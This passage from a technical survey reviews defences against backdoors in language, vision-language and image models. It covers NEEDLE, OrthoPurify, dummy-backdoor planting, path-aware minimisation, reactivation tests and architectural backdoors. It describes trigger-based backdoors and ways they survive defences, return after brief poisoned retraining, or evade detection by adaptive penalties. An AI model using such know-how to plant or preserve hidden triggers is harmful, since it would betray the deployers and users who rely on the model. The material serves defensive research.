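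The rise occurs because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse. Kim and colleagues estimate four refusal directions from 100 pairs of refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts. One is the average difference between the two groups, adjusted in a similar way to b. The other three capture how the pairs vary around that average. Removing all four at one layer of Gemma lowered its refusal rate from 95% to 18% on requests it had previously refused. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 56% and 81%.

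For the insult backdoor in Gemma, the backdoor direction had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the main refusal direction and 0.40 with the space spanned by all four refusal directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of only a few hundredths. Protecting a single refusal direction therefore misses most of the overlap.

NEEDLE puts the four directions in the columns of a matrix R and takes u, the part of b at right angles to all of them:

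u = b − R(Rᵀb),

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

This meets both requirements exactly. Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix still satisfies bᵀW′ = 0. Because Rᵀu = 0, it also satisfies RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so its contribution to the refusal directions is unchanged for any given input.

In a two-dimensional example, refusal lies along r = (1, 0) and the backdoor along b = (0.6, 0.8). One column of W is (2, 1), so its backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The vector u is (0, 0.8), so ‖u‖² = 0.64.

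| | Column of the matrix | Backdoor component | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Protected projection | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

Protecting the refusal directions makes the edit larger, moving the column by 2.5 instead of 2. The closer the backdoor is to the refusal directions, the larger the edit has to be, and if b lies entirely within the refusal space, u is zero and the edit is impossible. A backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests comes closest to this. With the usual estimate, its similarity to the refusal space was 0.86 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would make the edit almost twice as large as a plain projection. For this attack, Kim and colleagues therefore compute μ_t and μ_o from the same ordinary response, placed once after the triggered prompt and once after the clean one, so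 that their difference no longer includes the contrast between a refusal and an answer.

The defender edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so refusals can drift even though every matrix meets the two conditions. After each edit, NEEDLE uses ridge regression, which is linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to fit a small correction to the feed-forward block's output. The correction restores the original refusal components and adds nothing along b.

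With the insult backdoor in Gemma, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four reduced it to 6.7, and adding the correction reduced it to 5.8, so most of the benefit came from the additional directions. Editing all 34 layers instead of only some lowered the ASR from 3% to 0% but raised the loss on standard ability tests from 0.2% to 4.1%.

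### Results for NEEDLE

Kim and colleagues used three kinds of backdoor: insults, refusals of harmless requests, and a fixed secret key in computer code. Each had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and one by a phrase giving the current year. The table shows averages over the six attacks. Each cell gives the ASR, the relative loss on ability tests and the change in harmful responses, so a negative second or third number is an improvement.

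| Defence | Gemma: ASR (%) / ability lost (%) / harmful responses (points) | Qwen: ASR (%) / ability lost (%) / harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 / – / – | 99.1 / – / – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 / 0.5 / +4.0 | 5.0 / 0.7 / −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 / −0.8 / +1.4 | 65.4 / −2.0 / −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.4 / −0.7 / +6.0 | 29.6 / −1.9 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 14.8 / +19.8 | 63.3 / 4.5 / +3.6 |
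| BD-VAX | 37.6 / −1.6 / +6.5 | 27.8 / −3.9 / +1.4 |

CROW and BD-VAX can both be used without knowing the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX trains additional models with and without artificial backdoors, and uses the differences between them to choose which parts to suppress.

The fairest comparison is with the baseline that also uses the trigger and trains the model to give normal answers to prompts containing it. This simple method had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than NEEDLE in seven of the eight tests with insults and refusals. Its high average ASR comes entirely from the code backdoors, where the rate stayed between 84% and 92%, while NEEDLE lowered it to zero.

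Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of data. Kim and colleagues had trained the models to ignore the code backdoor's trigger except in programming requests. The fine-tuning baseline used 100 general instructions with the trigger added, so most of them would not have activated the backdoor, and training had little to correct. NEEDLE estimated its direction from programming prompts. Fine-tuning on programming prompts with the trigger would better test whether editing the weights has an advantage here.

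NEEDLE's clearest weakness was the refusal backdoor in Qwen, where the ASR was 11.5% with the trigger word and 15.5% with the trigger year. Without a trigger, the model gave the attacker's refusal to at most 1.5% of prompts, so the backdoor still had an effect. In Gemma, the ASR for the insult backdoor with the trigger word was 3%, the same as the rate without a trigger.

Qwen's average change in harmful responses is misleading because one model heavily influences it. That model answered 57% of harmful requests before the edit, and its rate fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five, the rate rose by about 1.2 points on average. Small rises in points can also be large relative to a model's starting rate. With one refusal backdoor, Gemma's rate more than doubled, from 6.8% to 15.9%. Fine-tuning with the known trigger raised it more, to 18.7%.

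These backdoors were all in LoRA adapters, which confine the change to each matrix to a few directions. A backdoor that training has spread over all the weights might be harder to capture with a single direction per layer. Kim and colleagues tested this with the insult backdoor and its trigger word. In fully fine-tuned models, NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 5% in Gemma and to 2% in Qwen. Harmful responses rose by 1.3 and 2.5 points respectively, while ability stayed the same or improved slightly. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma with an adapter, the ASR fell to 0.5% and harmful responses did not change. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack, and not the refusal backdoor, which had been the hardest to remove.

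### Directions in the weight update

NEEDLE requires a known trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, which avoids this requirement by comparing weights instead of activations. The method applies to models that describe images or answer questions about them. In these models, an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process. Developers often fine-tune only this adapter, so a poisoned dataset can put a backdoor there.

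The defender needs the public pretrained weights, W_pre, and a small set of clean examples, but not an independently trained clean model. She subtracts W_pre from the suspect weights, W_bd, to find the update ΔW that fine-tuning produced. She also fine-tunes W_pre on 64 clean examples for eight steps, which gives a second update that roughly shows what harmless training would have changed.

A singular value decomposition then gives the ten main input directions of each update, which form the columns of V_bd for the suspect update and V_pb for the clean one. To compare them, the defender decomposes their product:

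V_bdᵀ V_pb = P diag(cos θ_1, …, cos θ_10) Qᵀ.

The numbers θ_i are the principal angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both updates share a direction, and an angle near 90° means that the suspect update has a direction almost entirely missing from the clean one. OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions in a matrix D, and computes

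W_new = W_bd − ΔW D Dᵀ.

Suppose the layer has three inputs. The suspect update mainly uses the first and third, and the clean update mainly uses the first and second. The angles between these two sets of input directions are 0° and 90°, and the third input is the hijacked direction. Removing it changes a row (2, 0, 1) of the suspect update to (2, 0, 0). In effect, this resets the layer to its pretrained behaviour for the third input and keeps the rest of the update. It is a selective version of the adapter reset and, like a full reset, cannot remove a backdoor already in the pretrained weights.

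Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with six attacks on two tasks. The attacks were meant to make the model output a fixed phrase saying that the user had been hacked. Among them, ISSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer. Most attacks had an ASR above 95% before OrthoPurify. Afterward, the phrase did not appear for any of the 512 test images in any of the 24 combinations of model, attack and task. The table shows the effect on normal performance. The caption score, CIDEr, measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100, and the question score measures accuracy.

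| Clean performance before → after | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 121.5 → 125.9 | 76.9 → 77.5 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 84.2 → 80.0 |
| Blended trigger | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.8 → 65.5 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 83.6 → 86.0 |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.2 | 76.1 → 79.7 | 68.0 → 69.8 | 84.9 → 84.6 |
| ISSBA | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 66.0 → 64.9 | 83.1 → 84.8 |
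| TrojVLM | 107.7 → 130.1 | 75.4 → 76.7 | 79.2 → 74.1 | 83.7 → 81.3 |
| VLOOD | 117.4 → 121.8 | 70.2 → 61.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

Performance rose in 15 of the 24 cases. The largest loss was 8.8 points, for LLaVA's question answering after the VLOOD attack. Fine-tuning the backdoored LLaVA on 1,000 clean examples was far less effective, leaving the ASR of five of the six captioning attacks above 83%.

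However, Yang and colleagues do not report how well a new adapter performs after training on the same 64 or 1,000 clean examples, which is the natural baseline for a partial reset. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much useful learning OrthoPurify preserves.

Yang and colleagues provide a good control for the choice of directions. For the visible patch, removing three hijacked directions took away 3.4% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Removing three random directions from the same ten left an average ASR of 71%, with large differences between runs. Removing the three that agreed best with the clean update left an ASR of 84% and lowered the caption score by about nine points. When they kept only the hijacked directions, the ASR was low. The hijacked directions were therefore necessary for the attack but depended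 on other parts of the update to produce the attacker's phrase.

OrthoPurify also removed directions from every clean model that Yang and colleagues tested, so a large angle does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Removing them lowered LLaVA's question score from 71.0 to 66.9, while the other three scores rose. The effect also depends on the clean examples. With photographs from a different collection, the ASR of the patch attack still fell to zero, but the caption score dropped from 121.5 to 111.8.

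The method also worked on backdoors that were not confined to adapters. When the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, the ASR fell from 100% to zero for both attacks tested. When the backdoor was in the image encoder alone, the ASR fell from 97% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on clean images.

An attacker who knows the method can penalise any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions, which makes the angles smaller. At the default threshold of 50°, this kept the ASR above 91% for a wide range of penalties. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to zero, but also lowered the caption score by up to 8.5 points. Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance, which a defender can measure without the trigger. But their default settings are inconsistent with this advice, and a defender who used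 them would not notice that the attack still worked.

### Planting a second backdoor

A defender without the trigger or the pretrained weights may still be able to guess what the attacker wants. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses this guess to plant a second backdoor, then trains the model to ignore it. This training is meant to disable the unknown backdoor too.

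The method relies on triggers with the same purpose having similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they averaged the trigger-activated change (TAC) of the last token over 50 examples, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a style.

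In the toy network, this would correspond to two triggers that activate the same trigger neuron in version A. Training the network to ignore one trigger could reduce the neuron's outgoing weight, which would disable both. The similarity suggests but does not show a shared pathway, because both triggers make the model begin a harmful answer. Their activations could be similar for that reason alone, even if the signals arrive by different routes.

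To remove a backdoor from a finished model, the defender first trains it to answer 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic". The training data also includes refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model does not become harmful in general. The defender then trains the model to refuse requests that contain the dummy trigger. The method requires harmful answers for the first step and refusals for the second, but no clean reference model. The table gives the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests containing its trigger that the model does not refuse.

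| ASR before → after (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 → 1.0 | 84.9 → 1.0 | 77.8 → 0.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 → 7.1 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 |
| Rare grammar | 77.8 → 2.0 | 74.8 → 1.0 | 54.6 → 0.0 |

These reductions are large, including for the two kinds of trigger that head pruning barely affected, although the models and attacks differed. Each figure comes from 99 requests, so 1% is a single request. For Llama, fine-tuning on ordinary refusals left the ASR at 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers, and CROW left it at 76% or more.

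On a 0-to-10 scale of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points, Qwen's changed by less than 0.2 in either direction, and Mistral's fell by 0.4 to 0.6 from about 4.6. When the defender controlled training and could plant the dummy backdoor alongside the unknown one, Mistral's score did not fall, and the attack success rate after removal was still at most 3% in all three models.

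The method may lower ASR partly by making the models refuse more often, not only by breaking the link with the trigger. When no trigger was present, the share of harmful requests that one Qwen model answered fell from 23% to 1%. A backdoor that adds an insult to harmless answers is a better test, because removing it does not involve refusals. On that backdoor, the method lowered Mistral's ASR from at least 96% to at most 3%, though the model's helpfulness score again fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

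The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also does not show how much the planting step contributes, because that baseline trained the model to refuse requests without a dummy trigger. Training a model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting it as a trigger would isolate the effect of planting. This training alone might help against the random string, because an unfamiliar word apparently activated the unknown backdoor some of the time in Llama. Before the defender had planted anything, Llama gave harmful answers to 33% of requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of requests without a trigger.

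The method also worked when one model contained three unknown backdoors, reducing the ASR of each to about 4% or less, and after full fine-tuning of a small Qwen model, where the ASR fell to between 2% and 6%. But the defender has to guess the attacker's purpose correctly. Using a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different purposes, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They did not test the method against an attacker who deliberately makes the trigger's activation changes differ from the dummy's.

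## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

Most of the results so far are ASRs that researchers measured straight after applying a defence. An ASR near zero shows that the original trigger no longer makes the network predict the target class. It does not show how close the network still comes to predicting that class, or how much of the trigger's pathway remains.

In version A of the toy network, the trigger neuron has an activation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 1. If a defender lowers this weight to w, the target class scores 10w against 4, so the attack succeeds only if w is above 0.4. The ASR is zero at both w = 0.35 and w = 0. But if later training raised w by 0.1 at each step, the attack would work again after one step from 0.35 and after five steps from 0. A stronger trigger could also restore the attack at w = 0.35 without any training. If the attacker raised the neuron's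 activation from 10 to 12, the target class would score 4.2 at w = 0.35 but still 0 at w = 0.

Even the network with w = 0 differs from one that never had the backdoor, because its trigger neuron still activates on the trigger. Training changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the neuron's activation, so a few poisoned examples would raise w quickly. A network never trained on the trigger would first have to learn to detect it.

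### Comparing a defended model with a clean one

In a reactivation test, researchers check for remnants of the backdoor by training the defended model briefly on a few poisoned examples and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) again. A rise alone is weak evidence, because poisoned examples can teach any network a backdoor. Researchers therefore need to give the same training to a control model that never had the backdoor. If the defended model's ASR rises sooner than the control's, part of the backdoor probably remained after the defence. They have to compare the two models before the control learns the backdoor, because afterwards both have a high ASR regardless of what the defence left behind.

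Two papers from 2024 tested whether existing defences remove backdoors or only suppress them. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers treated with five defences and trained each for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean, and the number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number the attacker had originally used.

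Networks treated with any of the five defences regained a high attack success rate (ASR) after further training that included a few triggered images. The average recovery was about 82% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 85% for Feature Shift Tuning, two of the best defences by the usual measure. The other three were two fine-tuning methods and one that reconstructs the trigger. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the few triggered images alone don't explain the recovery.

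One reference method, exact purification, did keep the ASR low after the further training. It fine-tunes the backdoored network on images that carry the real trigger but are correctly labelled, which a defender can do only if she knows the trigger. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, it lowered the average ASR of four attacks from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the ASR was still only 2.2% after the further training. A lasting defence is therefore possible, at least with the right training data.

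### The path back to the backdoored network

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W_0, with those of the defended network, W_1:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_0 + t W_1.

The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the defended one at t = 1. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other defences, it had already risen above 20% in the half of the path nearer the backdoored network. Min and colleagues conclude that these defences stop too soon, at weights where the trigger fails but a little training can restore the backdoor.

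The toy network's single weight, w, shows what going further could mean. In the backdoored network, w = 1. If the defence ends at w = 0, the mixed weight is 1 − t, and the attack works whenever t is below 0.6. For the attack to work only when t is below 0.2, the defence would have to end at w = −2, where the trigger counts strongly against the target class. Unlike training on clean images alone, exact purification encourages such a weight because it includes triggered images with other labels.

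Their proposed defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to reach such weights without the real trigger. It minimises

average of L( f(W + ρ (W_0 − W) / ‖W_0 − W‖; x), y ),

where L is the usual loss, W holds the current weights and ρ is a chosen distance. At each training step, PAM moves the weights a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there and applies it to W. If w is 0.3 in the toy network and ρ is 0.5, the gradient comes from a network with w = 0.8, where the trigger still works. Training keeps lowering w until the attack fails even after the step back, which requires w to be below −0.1.

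The images x include clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. The reconstruction comes from one of the five defences that had regained a high ASR, which suggests that the step back towards W_0 accounts for much of the improvement. The table gives average ASRs before and after the further training, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| ASR before → after further training (%) | Exact purification | PAM |
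|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.3 → 2.2 | 2.2 → 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.7 → 3.2 | 1.2 → 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.5 → 2.2 | 1.4 → 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.0 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 7.5 |

PAM came close to exact purification on the two CIFAR datasets. It was weaker against SSBA, whose ASR rose again to about 14% with ResNet-50 and on Tiny-ImageNet. Min and colleagues describe the drop in BA as around two points, which fits CIFAR-10, but BA fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

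They also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender usually does not know which attack was used. They suggest choosing ρ to keep BA above a set level, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3.

### Changing the trigger instead of the model

Because further training requires access to the weights, Min and colleagues also tested whether changing the input could have the same effect. They trained a small network to add a faint change to each triggered image, so that the defended model would respond as its retrained copy did. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR of the defended models by an average of 66 percentage points. Changes designed against one defence produced an average ASR of 32% against the others.

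This test also needs clean networks as a control, because small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any image classifier. The changes found by the first version of the method fooled even networks that had never had a backdoor. Min and colleagues then penalised changes that also fooled the exactly purified network, and the resulting changes had little effect on clean networks, partly because of the penalty. Still, the changes must have exploited something that the defended networks had and the clean ones lacked.

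*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) also looked for small changes to the trigger that make it work again. It introduces a separate measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, which estimates how much of the backdoor remains after a defence by comparing the backdoored network A, the defended network D and a clean network C.

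In each layer, the researchers choose the neurons with a large trigger-activated change (TAC) in A. They record the activations of the neurons in the same positions in all three networks, using triggered images. They then calculate S_DA, the similarity between the activations in D and A, and likewise S_CA for the clean network. The similarity score, centred kernel alignment, measures whether two networks arrange the same images in the same way, and equals 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. The coefficient averages a rescaled version of this similarity over N layers:

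BEC = (1/N) Σ_l (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA).

The rescaling gives the backdoored network a value of 1 and the clean network a value of 0. For example, if S_DA is 0.8 and S_CA is 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

In a comparison of three attacks and three defences, the coefficient stayed high although the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant. However, a defended network normally starts from the backdoored network's weights, while the clean network was trained separately. The defended and backdoored networks may therefore represent ordinary objects similarly, and triggered images also contain those objects. A neuron in the clean network may also have a different function from the neuron in the same position in the backdoored network, which would lower S_CA, the measured similarity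 between those two networks, and raise the coefficient. Calculating the coefficient for an exactly purified network would show how much of the score comes from shared starting weights.

The coefficient would be most useful if it predicted how easily a backdoor returns. Evidence for this would be a correlation, across defended models, between the coefficient and the ASR after reactivation. The comparison with the ordinary ASR cannot show this because it does not measure return. A defender also cannot calculate the coefficient for a model of unknown origin, because the calculation requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean counterpart.

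### Five poisoned examples after a projection

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) applied the reactivation test to low-rank adapters in language models, mostly using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. That model's adapter was trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones, and the trigger made the model output a malicious command.

For each adapted layer, Fu and Gao add short phrases to ordinary prompts and find the direction d along which the adapter's output varies most as a result. They then project d out of U, the output side of the adapter UV, and leave V unchanged. This reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% over 240 prompts with the trigger or similar phrases. Polite phrases such as "thank you" worked as well as the real trigger for finding d, because an adapter's strongest output direction tends to dominate its response to any added phrase.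 The projection is therefore not specific to backdoors. When they applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to answer briefly, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters.

For the test, they merged each defended adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows the ASR before this training and after one and two epochs. The two-sided projection also removes a direction from V. Its row comes from three runs with 50 test prompts each, and the other rows come from a single run with 12 prompts.

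| Starting model | ASR before (%) | After one epoch (%) | After two epochs (%) | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.27 |
| Benign adapter | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.02 |
| Poisoned adapter with U set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.27 |
| One-sided projection | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Two-sided projection | 0 | 48.7 | 100 | 1.72 |
| NEEDLE, as adapted by Fu and Gao | 58.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.08 |
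| Six directions removed from both sides | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.98 |
| The same, with benign directions added | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 2.65 |

The model with the one-sided projection and the clean base model both started at an ASR of 0%. After one epoch of training on five examples, the backdoor had returned in the projected model, but the base model had not yet learned it, which suggests that the projection left part of the backdoor in place. By the second epoch, the base model had learned the backdoor too, so an ASR of 100% at that point is not evidence that any of the original backdoor remained. After three epochs, every model in the table was at 100%.

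The loss gives a finer comparison because it measures how low a probability the model assigns to the attacker's output. If it is the usual average over tokens, a loss of 0.40 corresponds to a typical probability of 67% per token, and a loss of 2.27 to about 10%. The projected model was already close to producing the command, even though it never did so in the static test.

The intermediate percentages are rough because, with only 12 prompts, each prompt changes the result by 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the last row of the table with 50 prompts and three runs gave 43.3% after two epochs instead of 25%. The contrast between the base model and the one-sided projection is much more reliable, since in the larger test the base model again went from 0% to 100% and a projected adapter with three triggers again reached 100% after one epoch.

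The figure for the two-sided projection varies more with the details. In other 12-prompt tests, it returned to between 92% and 100% after one epoch, depending on the version, and to 100% after two epochs for every version. Removing one direction from each side therefore at best delayed the backdoor's return.

Setting U to zero fully resets the adapter and, as expected, gave almost exactly the base model's results. This mainly confirms that the procedure produces consistent results for equivalent models and that the adapter contained the whole backdoor.

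With NEEDLE, the trigger still worked on 58.3% of prompts before the five examples, so the later rise was not the return of a suppressed backdoor. The result is also weak evidence about NEEDLE as Kim and colleagues published it, because Fu and Gao tested an adaptation. The published edit protects the model's refusal directions but still removes the backdoor direction completely. The adaptation protects the main direction of the adapter's clean output, so it leaves in place whatever part of the backdoor direction overlaps with that direction. On average, about 55% of the squared strength of the trigger's main direction remained.

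### What the projection leaves in place

Fu and Gao attribute the backdoor's return to what remains of the adapter's response to the trigger. One round of projection left 58% of the adapter's original response to the added phrases. As they then removed up to six directions from each side, one pair at a time, the remaining response fell to 12% and the attack success rate after one epoch fell steadily from 100% to 0%.

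Control experiments that changed the weights at random support this explanation. Adding noise to the poisoned adapter until its weights were as large as the benign adapter's left the ASR at 100% after one epoch. Randomly rotating the poisoned adapter's output directions, without changing the size of its weights, lowered the ASR to 0%. The backdoor's survival therefore depended on how the remaining weights aligned with the trigger's effect rather than on their size.

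Further training of the defended adapter itself could also restore the backdoor. For a layer's input z, the gradient for U is proportional to the average of g(Vz)ᵀ, where g measures how the layer's output should change to reduce the loss. After a one-sided projection, V still responds to the trigger, so training can restore the removed direction in U. The toy network with w = 0 is in the same position, because its trigger neuron still responds to the trigger.

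In the first step of such training, the removed direction received an average of 3.5% of the gradient's energy, about 31 times what a random direction would receive. But this direction was also one of the adapter's strongest. Measuring the same quantity in a benign adapter would show how much of this larger share is due to the backdoor.

Removing six directions from both sides solved the first-epoch problem, but it leaves a rank-8 adapter with at most two directions, so the defence is close to a full reset. It was also less reliable in other models. After one epoch, the ASR stayed at 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but returned to 100% in an InternLM model with 1.8 billion.

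The benign adapter is a stricter control than the base model because it shows what the user would have had if nobody had poisoned the data. Its resistance after two epochs came from what it had learned, since randomly rotating its output directions raised the ASR to 100%. Fu and Gao's last method fills the emptied part of the poisoned adapter with directions from a benign one. In the larger test, the ASR after two epochs was 43.3% with this method and 42% with the benign adapter alone. A defender who already has a good benign adapter would therefore gain no resistance by combining it with the poisoned one, but might keep some of the poisoned adapter's useful behaviour.

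### OrthoPurify's re-poisoning test

OrthoPurify, which removes the directions of a weight update that clean training does not share, did better in a test by Yang and colleagues. They took LLaVA models with two backdoors, a visible patch and TrojVLM, and fine-tuned the defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. The undefended and pruned models already had a high attack success rate (ASR) with 50 examples. The ASR rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify.

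Fine-pruning had first lowered the ASR to 0.6% for the patch and 3.7% for TrojVLM, so the later rise was a real return. The other pruning method, which deletes channels with unusually large weights, had left the ASR at 60% and 51%, so most of the ASR measured later was already there before the rise.

Another measurement may explain why fine-pruning failed. Yang and colleagues calculated how much of the weight update's energy along the hijacked directions remained after each defence. The pruning and fine-tuning methods kept at least 93%, and some increased it. OrthoPurify kept at most 17%, partly by design, since it deletes directions chosen in the same way. The results for the other methods still show that a defence can lower the ASR while leaving these parts of the weights almost untouched.

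Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Their test does not establish this, because it does not include a model that never had the backdoor. If such a model learned the trigger at the same rate as the purified one, the claim would hold, but if it learned more slowly, some of the backdoor must have survived OrthoPurify.

Fu and Gao found that projected adapters relearn a backdoor faster than a clean model, and Yang and colleagues found that OrthoPurify slows relearning compared with pruning. Both findings could be true of the same model, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Fu and Gao did not test OrthoPurify. They say that its evaluation covered only the ASR straight after the defence, but this is wrong, because Yang and colleagues also ran a re-poisoning test.

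The procedures also differ in ways that could affect the result. Fu and Gao projected a rank-8 adapter in a small text model and retrained it on five examples. Yang and colleagues removed several directions from the input side of each matrix in the larger adapter of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Removing input directions may make the layer less able to recognise the trigger, whereas projecting only U leaves that ability in V. Testing both projections on one model, with a clean control and the same poisoned examples, would show whether this difference matters.

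### When a dormant backdoor matters

Someone who can add poisoned examples to a model's later training can often plant a backdoor whether or not an old one survives. In Fu and Gao's main test, such an attacker needed one less epoch of training when remains of the old backdoor were present. The advantage was greater in the image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested, where clean networks still had a low ASR after five epochs. A surviving backdoor matters most when there are few poisoned examples, for instance because a filter has caught nearly all of them, or when the user keeps collecting data from the source that originally poisoned the model.

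Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images fully restored a patch backdoor that Iwahana and colleagues had weakened by pruning. Tests with poisoned examples do not show whether this will happen, so the relevant test for a user who plans to fine-tune on clean data is to continue training on clean data and measure the ASR as it proceeds.

Suppression can be enough if a single operator runs the model and never changes its weights. A ceiling on activations, for example, may then protect all of that operator's users. An attacker might still activate the backdoor with a modified trigger, since this requires only the ability to send inputs. The operator therefore needs evidence that suppression also blocks variants of the trigger.

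## Backdoors that resetting weights does not reach

A defender who doubts that a partial reset has removed a backdoor can reset every weight to a random value and retrain the network on clean data. This erases anything the attacker stored in the weights. But the defender usually keeps the architecture, the computational graph that defines the network's operations and how they connect. A backdoor in that graph remains after a complete reset of the weights.

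### Resetting every weight of three backdoored networks

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tested this with three kinds of backdoor in VGG-11, an image classifier. One came from poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, and another from editing the weights of a finished network by hand. The third was architectural, a fixed branch from the input image to a late layer, where it added a large signal if the image contained a small checkerboard. The peer-reviewed version of the paper (2023) specifies that an attacker using the architectural backdoor can use only standard components and has no control over the weights once the user has the model.

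All three attacks worked before any retraining. In the best of 50 networks for each attack, the checkerboard lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 10% with poisoned data, from 77% to 20% with edited weights and from 80% to 10% with the branch. Without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy only from 81% to 78%.

The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities, repeating the training 50 times for each attack. The networks that had carried either of the two weight-based backdoors now reacted to the checkerboard no more than a network that had never had a backdoor. In the networks with the branch, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. Without the checkerboard, these networks were modestly less accurate than a network without the branch.

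Bober-Irizar and colleagues report accuracy instead of attack success rate (ASR) because the attack has no target class. Under Liu and colleagues' measure for such attacks, an eightfold drop in accuracy is an ASR of 87.5% (1 − 1/8).

The weight-based backdoors were almost certain to disappear, since the retrained networks contained none of the attacker's weights and the new data contained no trigger. The branch was less certain to survive, because training could have led the later layers to cancel its signal. It also survived full retraining on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. A complete reset therefore removes what a network has learned but leaves in place the parts its designer fixed, such as this branch.

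### Why training did not cancel the branch

Write h(x) for the features that the ordinary layers compute from an image x, and d(x) for the output of the fixed branch. The later layers receive

z(x) = h(x) + d(x).

If d(x) is zero for every clean image, the training loss and its gradients are the same as in a network without the branch, so no gradient pushes the later layers to cancel the trigger's signal, however long the defender trains.

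This protection weakens if clean images sometimes activate the branch, because the network can then learn to subtract the branch's signal. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search to find backdoored architectures, a few epochs of fine-tuning removed the backdoors, except those with triggers that no real image could contain, such as negative pixel values.

They conclude that a lasting architectural backdoor needs a path from input to output without learnable parameters that could cancel the trigger, and a detector that does not depend on weights. The detector has to examine the original image because the attacker cannot predict what the trigger will look like after several layers that the defender has yet to train.

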